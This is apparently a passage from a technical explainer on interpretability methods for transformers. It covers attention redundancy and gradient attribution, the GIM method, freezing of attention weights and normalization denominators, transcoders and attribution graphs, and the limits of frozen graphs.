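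When positions are redundant, testing one at a time misses the features that direct attention, though it still detects the ones that supply the content. If we set the value at the first position to 0 and leave the scores alone, the output falls by half, because the attention weights don't depend on the values. But removing a feature that makes the head attend to that position seems to have no effect. One-at-a-time tests can therefore make the QK circuit look less important than it is.

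### Why the gradient vanishes

Gradients have the same blind spot. Let zⱼ be the score of position j and sⱼ its attention weight. Let L be the output we measure, and let gⱼ be the rate at which L changes with sⱼ when the other weights stay fixed. The softmax derivative and the chain rule give

∂L/∂zⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σ sⱼs_k g_k

where the sum runs over all positions k other than j. Because the weights add up to one, 1 − sⱼ equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

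∂L/∂zⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ s_k (gⱼ − g_k)

The gradient for score j depends on how much the contribution of position j differs from the contributions of the positions that would lose weight to it. If all the positions with appreciable weight contribute equally, every term in the sum has either a difference of zero or a tiny s_k, so the gradient is close to zero no matter how large the contributions are. For the scores (5, 5, 0), with g equal to 1 at the first two positions and 0 at the third, the gradient for the first score is 0.498 × 0.0034 × 1, or about 0.0017.

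Redundancy is a different problem from saturation. When two redundant positions each have a weight of 0.5, changing one position's score easily changes its weight, but the output doesn't depend on how the weight is divided between them.

Edin and colleagues also prove a bound. If all positions with a weight above some threshold ε have the same g, then for each of them

|∂L/∂zⱼ| ≤ ε sⱼ Σ |gⱼ − g_k|

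where the sum runs over the positions at or below the threshold. The values at the heavily weighted positions don't have to be identical, as long as they contribute equally to L. The bound is useful only when the remaining positions have little weight in total. A thousand positions with weights of 0.0005 hold half the attention between them, and the gradient can then be large.

### Earlier repairs for saturated softmax

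Before this work, Kramár and colleagues had corrected attribution patching for saturation. They found that it gave very low estimates to some queries and keys with large effects. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and uses gradients only from that point on:

estimated effect = Σₖ (new s_k − old s_k) g_k

Making this correction for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. In one test, Pythia-12B had to name the country for the city of Barcelona, and the replacement activations came from a prompt about Beijing. The correction greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that the method missed.

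The correction doesn't help with redundant keys. In the first example, removing one score changes the weights by −0.5, +0.5 and 0. Since g is 1 at the first two positions, the changes cancel and the estimate is zero. Kramár and colleagues would count this as correct, because they judge an estimate by the effect of patching one component alone. Changing a query, by contrast, changes all of its scores at once, so the recomputed weights already include the joint effect.

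*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses integrated gradients instead. The method scales all the scores together from zero, where every position has equal weight, to their actual values, and adds up the gradient over 64 steps. For the scores (8, 1, 0), multiplying the first score by its derivative credits it with only 0.01 of its position's weight, while the integral credits it with about 0.7. The paper uses the method to explain single attention weights. If it were applied to the output in the example with scores (5, 5, 0), it would credit each of the two redundant scores with 0.165, half of their joint effect.

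### Three changes to the backward pass

Edin and colleagues propose a method that takes less compute, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). It changes only how gradients pass back through the model, so the model's predictions stay the same.

GIM's new element is a softmax with a higher temperature in the backward pass. It divides all scores by a temperature T = 2 and recomputes the attention weights before taking the derivative. This makes the weights more even, changing (0.498, 0.498, 0.003) in the example to (0.480, 0.480, 0.039). The third position, whose contribution differs, now has enough weight to affect the comparison, and the gradient for the first score rises from 0.0017 to 0.0095. If all positions had the same content, the gradient would correctly stay at zero at any temperature, because moving attention between them would have no effect.

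The higher temperature only approximates the effect of changing several scores together. The researchers found it by trial and chose T = 2 from results for one model on two datasets. The exact value doesn't seem critical. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, one quality measure for Llama-3.2 1B was 0.64 at T = 1, 0.67 at T = 2 and 0.63 at T = 100.

GIM also holds the normalization denominators constant in the backward pass, which removes the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda described.

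The remaining change corrects an error in the opposite direction. When two quantities are multiplied, gradients count the effect of a shared cause twice. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, so the score is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but gradient times input gives 360, because it counts the input's effect once through the query and again through the key. GIM halves the gradient at three products: query times key, attention weight times value, and the product inside gated MLP layers. The rule comes from AttnLRP, an earlier attribution method. It is exact in this example because the input affects both factors equally. For a component that affects only the query, the rule gives half the actual effect, which is why Edin and colleagues call it an oversimplification.

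### How common redundancy is

To look for attention self-repair in real models, the researchers ranked attention weights by gⱼsⱼ and kept every query with a weight in the top 1 per cent. They then required at least two positions with a weight above 0.01. A query counted as a case of self-repair if the values of g at those positions were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below 10 per cent of their mean.

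The researchers found such cases in every input, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds, which they chose to get a countable set. The counts also cover all heads and layers, and even a short text gives a model many thousands of sets of attention weights. Redundancy is therefore easy to find among important attention weights, but the counts don't measure what share of a model's attention is redundant.

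The researchers then removed the two highest scores in each case. Removing them together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate removals, and removing three scores gave similar results. Small separate effects were expected because the researchers had selected cases with nearly equal g, but the test showed that the pattern holds for complete removals as well as for tiny changes. Gradients taken at the higher temperature were also closer to the joint effect than ordinary gradients were.

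### Benchmark results

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether a method can find the parts of a model that perform a task. The method ranks the connections between the model's components, called edges. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked edges and replaces the activations on the rest with those from a contrasting prompt. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains, where 0 is none and 1 is all of it. The score is the area under the curve of this measure against the share of edges kept, from 0 to 1. It can exceed 1 if the ranking leaves out edges that favour the wrong answer.

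GIM averaged a score of 2.13 across four models and several tasks, from completing sentences with the right name to answering science questions. The next-best gradient method that covered all the tasks, a form of integrated gradients, scored 1.56. Ordinary gradients scored 0.93 and a random ranking 0.27.

Exact patching of one edge at a time took too much compute for most of the tasks. On the name task, it slightly beat GIM in GPT-2 (2.30 against 2.24) but did much worse in Qwen-2.5 0.5B (1.21 against 2.02). Exact patching has no gradient error, so the Qwen result suggests that testing edges one at a time is itself part of the problem.

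A second benchmark score penalizes any distance from 1, regardless of whether a method rated an edge as helpful or harmful. On this score, GIM tied with integrated gradients at 0.07, and ordinary gradients were close behind at 0.08. GIM's advantage may therefore lie mainly in telling helpful edges from harmful ones, as Edin and colleagues suggest.

### Which change matters most

The table shows how much each change contributes on a task that takes less compute, ranking the words of an input by importance. The results are averages over five models and six datasets. Comprehensiveness is the average share of the model's output that disappears as the highest-ranked tokens are replaced one after another, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the same measure for the lowest-ranked tokens, so lower is better.

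| Changes to the backward pass | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Higher temperature | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Constant denominators | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Halving at products | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Temperature and denominators | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Temperature and halving | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Denominators and halving | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| All three | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from combining constant denominators with halving at products. Constant denominators do little without halving. The higher temperature, which is the change aimed at attention self-repair, adds only a little to the other two, so these results support it much less than GIM's overall scores might suggest.

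Constant denominators didn't help every model. In Qwen-2.5 3B, letting the denominators vary again raised comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets (from 0.63 to 0.81 on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset) and left it unchanged on the sixth. But sufficiency got worse on five of the six, so the evidence is mixed even for this model.

A later comparison supports the same conclusion. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reran many methods on the benchmark's validation data, ranking whole attention heads and MLP layers instead of edges. GIM scored 1.31 and AttnLRP, which also uses constant denominators and halving but keeps the ordinary softmax, scored 1.32. Without halving at the two attention products, the score was 0.85, and ordinary gradients scored 0.46. These results give no sign that the higher temperature helps when ranking whole components, though they don't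 completely isolate its effect because AttnLRP also treats the activation functions in MLP layers differently. A component usually affects the output through many paths, so losing the gradient in one softmax may not change its rank much.

Arora and colleagues also criticize the benchmark's main score. It has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can offset failures at others, and large circuits dominate the area. On their alternative score, which rewards small circuits that still give the right answer, GIM reached 0.42, AttnLRP 0.43 and integrated gradients with ten steps 0.47.

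### Alone or together with its substitutes

A method that gives a redundant position an importance of zero correctly measures the effect of changing that position alone. Edin and colleagues explain their objection with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would be fatal. If we prevent one soldier from firing, the prisoner still dies, so testing each soldier in turn suggests that both are innocent. We see their responsibility only if we prevent both shots.

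Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that the term, in standard usage, refers to causes that aren't necessary for the effects they contribute to. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers assume a cause must make a difference to its effect, and so systematically miss causes that are each sufficient on their own.

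Nanda recommends attribution patching as a quick first search and worries more about missed components than about false alarms, because researchers can weed out false alarms afterwards by patching the components it finds. But patching a redundant component alone shows no effect, so researchers would discard it at this step even if the first search had found it.

Whether to measure the joint effect depends on the causal question, as Edin and colleagues concede. Someone who plans to delete or edit a single component needs its individual effect, and a high joint score would be misleading. The joint effect is the right measure when a change reaches several interacting scores at once, such as a change to an early feature that both positions depend on. It is hard to know which later scores will change when an early feature does, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth.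 GIM assumes that all interacting scores always change, which its creators call naive.

One can also measure a different effect. A feature may determine an attention score, and the weight on that position may affect the output, without the output depending on the feature. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen.

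In Pythia-70M, a small model, Mueller studied a feature that helps continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis had kept only features that affected the model's prediction, and it didn't show how this one arose. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found a chain leading from features for single numbers to features for number sequences and then for increasing sequences. The same approach would reveal what drives a redundant attention score, but including every such local effect would soon make the graph too large to read.

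Measuring joint effects directly also takes a lot of compute. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete account of n components would need 2ⁿ runs, which is more than a billion for 30 components. Their method learns to rank components by training on sets of many sizes, with the components outside each set partly replaced. It leads the benchmark's official ranking with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a circuit needs only one of two redundant positions to produce the right answer, so even a very high score doesn't show that a method has found both.

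## What it means to freeze attention and normalization

GIM holds the normalization denominators constant when it computes gradients. Many other methods hold the attention weights constant as well. Researchers call this freezing. They run the model once on a prompt, record the attention weights and denominators, and use the recorded values in all later calculations for that prompt, even when a calculation changes the activations that determined them.

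Both operations have the form f(x) = M(x)x, a matrix times the input, where the matrix itself depends on the input. For normalization, M(x) divides every entry by σ(x). For attention, x stands for the vectors at all visible positions, and M(x) contains the attention weights. If the prompt produces the input x*, the frozen version is

f_frozen(x) = M(x*)x

At x*, the frozen function gives the same output as f. It is also linear, so each feature contributes its magnitude times a fixed number. In practice, researchers often leave the forward pass unchanged and only stop gradients from flowing through M(x), which gives the same contributions.

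Elhage and colleagues introduced freezing for attention in 2021, which let them study OV circuits separately from QK circuits. Researchers working on relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs, instead arrived at freezing because gradient-based contributions don't sum to the output.

### One reading, three measures

In the earlier example, a position has two perpendicular features of magnitudes 3 and 4, so its vector has length 5. If a neuron reads both features equally, its input is (x₁ + x₂)/|x| = 7/5 = 1.4. The table shows three ways to divide this input between the features.

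| Measure | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen contribution | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.096 | −0.096 | 0 |
| Effect of removal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With the denominator frozen at 5, the contributions are 3/5 and 4/5, and they add up to the neuron's input.

The true gradient accounts for the changing denominator. From the earlier derivative matrix, the slope is 0.128 − 0.096 = 0.032 for the first feature and −0.096 + 0.072 = −0.024 for the second. Multiplying each slope by its feature's magnitude gives 0.096 and −0.096. The second slope is negative because raising the larger feature weakens the reading of the smaller one by more than it strengthens its own reading.

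Removing either feature leaves only the other, which normalization rescales to a reading of 1 whatever its magnitude. The input therefore drops from 1.4 to 1 in both cases, a decrease of 0.4. Removing both features decreases the input by the full 1.4, so their interaction is −0.6.

### Why the gradient's contributions sum to zero

The zero in the table is not a coincidence of the numbers. Let f be any function that doesn't change when its input is rescaled, so that f(cx) = f(x) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and then setting c = 1 gives

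x₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + x₂ ∂f/∂x₂ + … = 0

The left side is the sum of gradient times activation over all coordinates, and it is zero however large f is. The sum over features is also zero, provided it includes the constant vector and the reconstruction error.

Rescaling the vector being normalized doesn't change a neuron's input, an attention score or a final logit, so the result applies to all three. It doesn't apply to a logit as a function of an early layer's vector, because the residual stream also carries that vector forward without normalizing it.

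The frozen function behaves differently. It is linear, so f(cx) = c f(x), and the same differentiation gives

x₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + x₂ ∂f/∂x₂ + … = f(x)

Freezing is therefore what makes the contributions add up to the output.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved a version of this result that includes ε, the small constant under the square root:

sum before LayerNorm = ε / (ε + variance) × sum after LayerNorm

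With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁵, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total passes back through the normalization.

Attention produces a different discrepancy. When the scores are products of the vectors that the head reads, gradient times activation sums to the head's output plus twice the attention-weighted covariance between scores and contents. For example, suppose two positions have scores of 2 and 0 and contents of 1 and 0. The output is 0.88, but the contributions sum to 1.30 because the gradient also includes the effect of changes in the attention weights. When the weights are frozen, the contributions sum to 0.88.

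Ali and colleagues therefore proposed treating both the attention weights and the normalization denominators as constants. In a transformer trained to recognize handwritten digits, the sum of the ordinary contributions was almost anticorrelated with the output. When both were frozen, the sum followed the output closely, apart from small deviations that the researchers attribute to bias terms.

They also tested whether freezing improves how contributions rank the parts of an input. For text, they replaced every word with a placeholder, restored the words in order of relevance, and tracked the probability of the correct class. They did the same with parts of images and molecules. Averaged over nine datasets, the area under the probability curve was 0.728 with ordinary gradients. Freezing only the attention weights raised it to 0.737, freezing only the normalization denominators to 0.777, and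 freezing both to 0.783. Nearly all of the gain came from freezing the denominators, whereas Edin and colleagues gained little from doing that alone.

### Transcoders

Freezing attention and normalization leaves the MLP layers nonlinear. A path from one feature to a later one through an MLP passes through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's slope depends on the input.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example of the difficulty in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a feature after the MLP, but not whether English surnames also activate the later feature or whether Polish surnames always do.

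Their solution is to replace each MLP layer with a transcoder. For an MLP input x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the entries of z are the feature magnitudes. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc, which determines how active the feature is. It also has a decoder vector, a column of W_dec, which it adds to the output in proportion to its magnitude. Training minimizes

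|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term makes the transcoder reproduce the MLP's output, so the transcoder can replace the MLP's computation. The second term keeps most features at zero. A sparse autoencoder has the same structure, but it learns to reproduce its own input, so it only describes that input vector.

Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. To compare them with sparse autoencoders, they examined 50 features of each type from Pythia-410M without knowing which type each one was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features.

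If a feature s and a later feature t are at the same position, the direct contribution of s to t is

magnitude of s × (decoder of s · encoder of t)

To account for normalization, Dunefsky and colleagues also multiply by a scaling constant measured on the prompt. They hold the attention weights fixed, because an earlier feature could otherwise affect a later one through the queries and keys in a very nonlinear way.

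### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own. They replaced every MLP in their 18-layer model with these transcoders, left attention and normalization unfrozen, and tested the result on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. Small errors in early layers change the inputs of later ones, so errors can build up.

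To study one prompt more closely, they construct a local replacement model. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record the attention weights, the normalization denominators, and the input and output of every MLP.
2. Replace each MLP with transcoder features, computed from the recorded inputs.
3. Use the recorded attention weights and denominators in place of the usual calculations. The value and output matrices of the attention heads stay, and so does the subtraction of the mean in LayerNorm, since these are linear.
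4. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the recorded MLP output minus the transcoders' reconstruction of it.

The result has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active.

The error terms guarantee this match regardless of how good the transcoders are. Even a transcoder that always produced zero would give an exact match, because the error term would contain the whole MLP output. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features describe what the model computes. Whether they do depends on how much of the result comes from features rather than errors, and on how the two models respond when something changes.

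### The edges of an attribution graph

An attribution graph displays the contributions in a local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits. For a source node s with magnitude aₛ and a target t, the edge is

A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

Here w(s→t) is the sum of all the linear paths from s to t. At each layer, a path either stays at the same position in the residual stream or moves to another one through an attention head. Moving through a head multiplies the vector by the recorded attention weight and the head's OV circuit. Each normalization along the way divides the vector by a recorded denominator. A path doesn't pass through another feature, since that would make it two edges.

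Suppose the normalization denominator at the input to the target's transcoder is 4. A feature at the same position has magnitude 6, and the dot product of its decoder with the target's encoder is 2, so its edge to the target is 6 × 2/4 = 3. Another feature has magnitude 5 and is at an earlier position, where the denominator is 2. An attention head gives that position a weight of 0.5, and the product of the target's encoder, the head's OV circuit and the feature's decoder is 0.8, so this feature's edge is 5 × 0.5 × 0.8/(2 × 4) = 0.25.

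On another prompt, the same head might give the earlier position a weight of 0.05, and the denominator at the target might be 8. The feature's edge would then be 0.0125, a twentieth of its former size, although the feature's magnitude is still 5. The graph for each prompt includes the right factor for that prompt, but not the features that made the factor large or small.

The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number that it compares with its threshold. The pre-activation is the dot product of the feature's encoder with the normalized residual stream. Each MLP output in the stream splits into features and an error term. Each attention output, with its weights frozen, is a weighted sum of earlier streams, which split in the same way. If we repeat this back to the first layer, only embeddings, features and errors remain, each multiplied by fixed numbers:

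pre-activation of t = Σₛ A(s→t) + constant

The constant contains the bias terms. The sum equals the feature's pre-activation even when the feature is inactive. It equals the activation only if the feature is active and its activation function leaves the value unchanged.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) extended the result from single edges to whole graphs. They combined transcoders with sparse autoencoders for attention outputs, and proved that the target's activation equals the sum of the contributions of all nodes with no incoming edges. They can therefore calculate, without ablating anything, how much of an activation a smaller graph accounts for, so self-repair can't distort the figure.

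An individual edge can be larger than the total, so a large edge doesn't mean that a feature accounts for most of the net result. Ge and colleagues studied a GPT-2 feature that is active inside square brackets. After an inner pair of brackets had closed, 314 per cent of its activation came from one earlier feature, and negative contributions, mostly from a feature for closing brackets, cancelled the excess.

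One backward pass, with gradients stopped at the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalization denominators, gives all the edges into one target. With around a hundred active features at each position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the logits, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. After this pruning, the edges into a target no longer add up exactly to its total input.

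### The case for freezing

One argument for freezing is that it reproduces the model's computation exactly on the prompt. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) confirmed this without transcoders by also freezing the nonlinear part of the MLP layers. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", it rebuilt the final vectors of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models from a single linear map, with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶, which is rounding error at the precision used.

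But a model that is exact at one point can still be wrong about changes away from it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at that point. In the example with magnitudes 3 and 4, the frozen reading has a slope of 0.2 for both features, while the true slopes are 0.032 and −0.024. The slope for the second feature even has the wrong sign, so if that feature's magnitude rises slightly, the frozen reading goes up while the real one goes down.

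Exactness also doesn't determine how to divide the credit. For the earlier product f = ab with a = 2 and b = 3, freezing b gives all 6 units to a, freezing a gives them all to b, and halving the gradient gives 3 to each. All three methods reproduce the output exactly. Freezing attention weights gives all the credit to the features that a head copies and none to those that direct its attention. Ali and colleagues point out that the query side then receives no relevance.

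Another argument for freezing is that it makes contributions well defined. They add up to the quantity under study and don't depend on the order in which one removes features or on a choice of comparison prompt. One can then state what share of a feature's input comes from the errors, or how much a simplified graph leaves out. With ordinary gradients through normalization, the contributions would add up to zero, so such shares would be meaningless.

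However, the fact that frozen contributions add up doesn't mean they correctly predict the effect of removing a feature. In the example, the frozen contributions of 0.6 and 0.8 both exceed the true effect of 0.4. For a small feature perpendicular to everything else at its position, the true effect of removal lies almost exactly halfway between the frozen contribution and gradient times activation. This is because removing a feature of magnitude a reduces the squared length by a², a reduction that freezing leaves out and gradient times activation counts twice. With magnitudes of 1 and 10, the values for the first feature are 0.0995 when frozen, 0.0945 for removal and 0.0887 for gradient times activation.

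A single normalization therefore gives no reason to expect frozen contributions to predict the effect of removal better than gradients do. In whole models, though, frozen contributions seem to predict it better. *RelP* (2025) compared attribution patching with a relevance method that freezes nonlinearities, using 100 prompts about two people and a gift. In eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, the relevance method's estimates agreed better with activation patching, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. The method also changes how gradients pass through products and MLP neurons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing attention and normalization.

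The remaining argument for freezing is that it separates what a head moves between positions from why the head moves it. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show how features contribute to attention scores, but argue that knowing what a head copies is already very informative.

This separation can hide a feature's importance when the feature acts mainly through the part left out. Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the attribution graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that the word acts mainly by directing attention. A reader of the graph alone could conclude that it is unimportant.

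Ge and colleagues state the objection more generally. They write f(x) as W(x)x plus a constant and treat W(x) as fixed. They call the resulting contributions trivial unless one also explains W(x) or shows that it is nearly constant. For important attention weights, they then divide the attention scores among pairs of features. The squared normalization denominator is also a sum over pairs of features, so one could in principle explain it the same way.

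How much the omission matters depends on the question. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" after text such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" feed features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen describe the edges between features as exact, conditional on the attention weights and normalization denominators. This case suits freezing because the features for the planned word are active at the same position where the model chooses the article, so the step from "accountant" to "an" doesn't require moving information between positions. Frozen attention would hide more if the question were how the model found the relevant words in the prompt.

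### Neurons instead of transcoders

Freezing doesn't require transcoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, which avoids the need for error terms. They turn every nonlinear operation into multiplication by a constant:

| Operation | Formula | What is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x / RMS(x) | RMS(x) |
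| SiLU activation function | x · sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) |
| Attention | Σ weight · value | the weights |

SiLU, the nonlinear function in many current MLP layers, multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.88 still gives the correct output, because 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, but it gives a slope of 0.88 instead of the true slope of 1.09.

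The MLP layers in these models also multiply the SiLU output by a second input. Like GIM, the method halves the gradient at this product, so that the contributions still add up to the output.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb should be "like" and not "likes". They ranked neurons by frozen attribution, kept the top-ranked ones as the circuit, and tested it in the original model by replacing every other neuron's activation with its average. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, and removing those neurons almost eliminated it. The method needed one backward pass and generally did better than integrated gradients with ten.

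The evaluation used the unfrozen model, so it is good evidence that frozen attributions can find the important neurons. It tests how they rank neurons, but not whether each contribution has the right size. The test sentences also follow a few simple templates.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method to group neurons automatically and describe each group in words. It found that, from the fourth layer on, the eight preceding tokens were increasingly insufficient to explain why a neuron was active. The method stops gradients through queries and keys, so a token counts when its content reaches the neuron but not when it only helps a head attend to another token.

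### Image generators

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the local replacement model to FLUX.1 schnell, which generates an image by removing noise in four steps. FLUX.1 schnell keeps separate residual streams for text and image positions, and its attention layers pass information between them. Frozen attention therefore produces edges between text features and image features in both directions.

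Diffusion models add another source of context. At each step, FLUX scales and shifts its normalized vectors and layer outputs by amounts that depend on how much noise is left. These amounts are constant within a step, so they preserve the linearity, but an edge recorded at one step may have a different strength at another. Each graph therefore covers one target feature at one layer, position and step. Mazur and colleagues also give the transcoders the step number. Without it, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

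At the resolution the researchers studied, the model has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. A graph for an image feature contains about 10,000 nodes, and computing it takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on a modern AI processor. To make the graphs readable, they add up each feature's contributions over all positions. This preserves the total, but a feature that raises the target from one position and lowers it from another can then appear to have no effect.

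### One denominator for many texts

All these methods record new frozen values for each input. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) instead takes softmax denominators from a single calibration text and reuses them for other texts. This works only if the denominators are similar across texts, in which case a token's weight no longer depends on the tokens around it.

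Gibson looked for such stability in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. For a given query, an approximate formula for the attention weight on position i is

weight(i) = pᵢcᵢ / (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …)

where pᵢ is the head's preference for that position and cᵢ is a factor that depends on the token there. The preferences add up to one, so the denominator is a weighted average of the token factors. If a head spreads its preference over hundreds of positions and the factors differ little, the average is nearly the same for any text with a similar mix of words. If a head concentrates on a few positions, the average depends on the particular tokens there.

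Gibson chose six heads with broad preferences and fixed the current token as "the", halfway through the context window. With the denominators fixed at their values from the calibration text, each surrounding token adds a fixed amount to a neuron's input, multiplied by a factor for its position. One can calculate these amounts from the weights without running the model on more text. Gibson used them to find neurons that respond to the general character of a text, including one that distinguishes British from American spelling. Words such as "favour", "colour" and "centre" raise its input, and "favor", "color" and "center" lower it. The method can find a neuron even if the calibration text doesn't activate it.

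Gibson reports that the approximate attention patterns typically place about 5 per cent of the attention weight differently from the true ones. This error comes from separating position and content in the formula, before any denominators are reused. Gibson gives no single error figure for reusing denominators, but finds them moderately stable across 1,000 web texts. They varied most in three of the six heads, because these heads emphasize common words such as "the" and "of" to different degrees, and the frequency of these words differs between texts. Computer code, which uses these words unusually, produced outlying denominators in two of the heads.

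## What frozen attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph reproduces the model's output exactly on the prompt it was built for, but it can still omit what determined that output. The graph treats attention weights and normalization denominators as constants, so it has no edges for the influence of features that act by changing them. It also has no nodes for features that other features kept inactive. The transcoders can misrepresent chains of features, and whatever they fail to reproduce goes into error terms.

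### Missing attention circuits

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features for the earlier token "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit, but it doesn't show why the model copied that word instead of "visiting" or "sad".

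Induction heads produce this kind of repetition. They attend to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. The match affects only the attention score, so freezing the attention weights removes it from the graph. Researchers had explained induction in small attention-only models using earlier methods, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a step backwards.

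Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the match gives "Sally" an attention score of 5 and ten other positions score 0. Suppose also that the head copies a "Sally" feature of magnitude 5 without rescaling it. "Sally" gets 94 per cent of the weight, so the head passes on 4.7. Without the match, all eleven positions would have equal weight and the head would pass on 0.45. The frozen graph attributes the whole 4.7 to the "Sally" feature and nothing to the match, although 90 per cent of the contribution depends on the match.

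A multiple-choice question gave a similar result. The researchers asked the model in what year World War II ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C, and it chose B. In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", together with a direct path from the letter "B". The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. If the model had wrongly attended to option C, the graph would presumably have the same shape, with "C" in place of "B".

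Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They guessed that attention heads use the features to find the right option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later supported this guess by explaining the attention scores.

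Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. The graphs correctly show what the heads copied, but they hold fixed where the heads attend, which is the interesting step. The researchers chose case studies in which attention patterns were not the main part of the computation, so the successes in those studies don't indicate how often a frozen graph would explain an arbitrary prompt.

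A frozen graph also doesn't show which heads carried the information, because each edge adds up all the paths between two features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared GPT-2 with a model trained to have sparse attention. To account for 90 per cent of an edge, the sparse model needed less than a third as many heads as GPT-2 and about a sixteenth as many pairs of query and key positions, so a single edge in an ordinary model can combine many paths.

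### Missing denominators

Ameisen and colleagues tested how far the frozen local replacement model departs from their 18-layer model by making the same change to the activations at one token position in both models. They added a random vector or a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or altered an earlier feature. At each later layer, they subtracted the original activations from the changed ones, which gave one vector for the effect in the real model and one for the effect in the replacement.

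One layer after the intervention, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the real effect, and r is the length of the predicted effect divided by that of the real one, then

error = 1 + r² − 2r × cosine

With a cosine of 0.8, the error is at least 0.36 for any r, and an error of 0.4 corresponds to an r of 0.6 or 1. The reported figures are averages, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the error after one layer came from the direction of the predicted effect and little from its size.

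Errors compounded over further layers. The directions gradually became less accurate, and the magnitudes became much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing denominators are the cause. In the real model, a change that increases the residual stream's norm also weakens the next layer's response, but the frozen model leaves out this weakening. If the frozen model overestimated the effect of a change by 10 per cent at every layer, its prediction would be 2.6 times the true value after ten layers.

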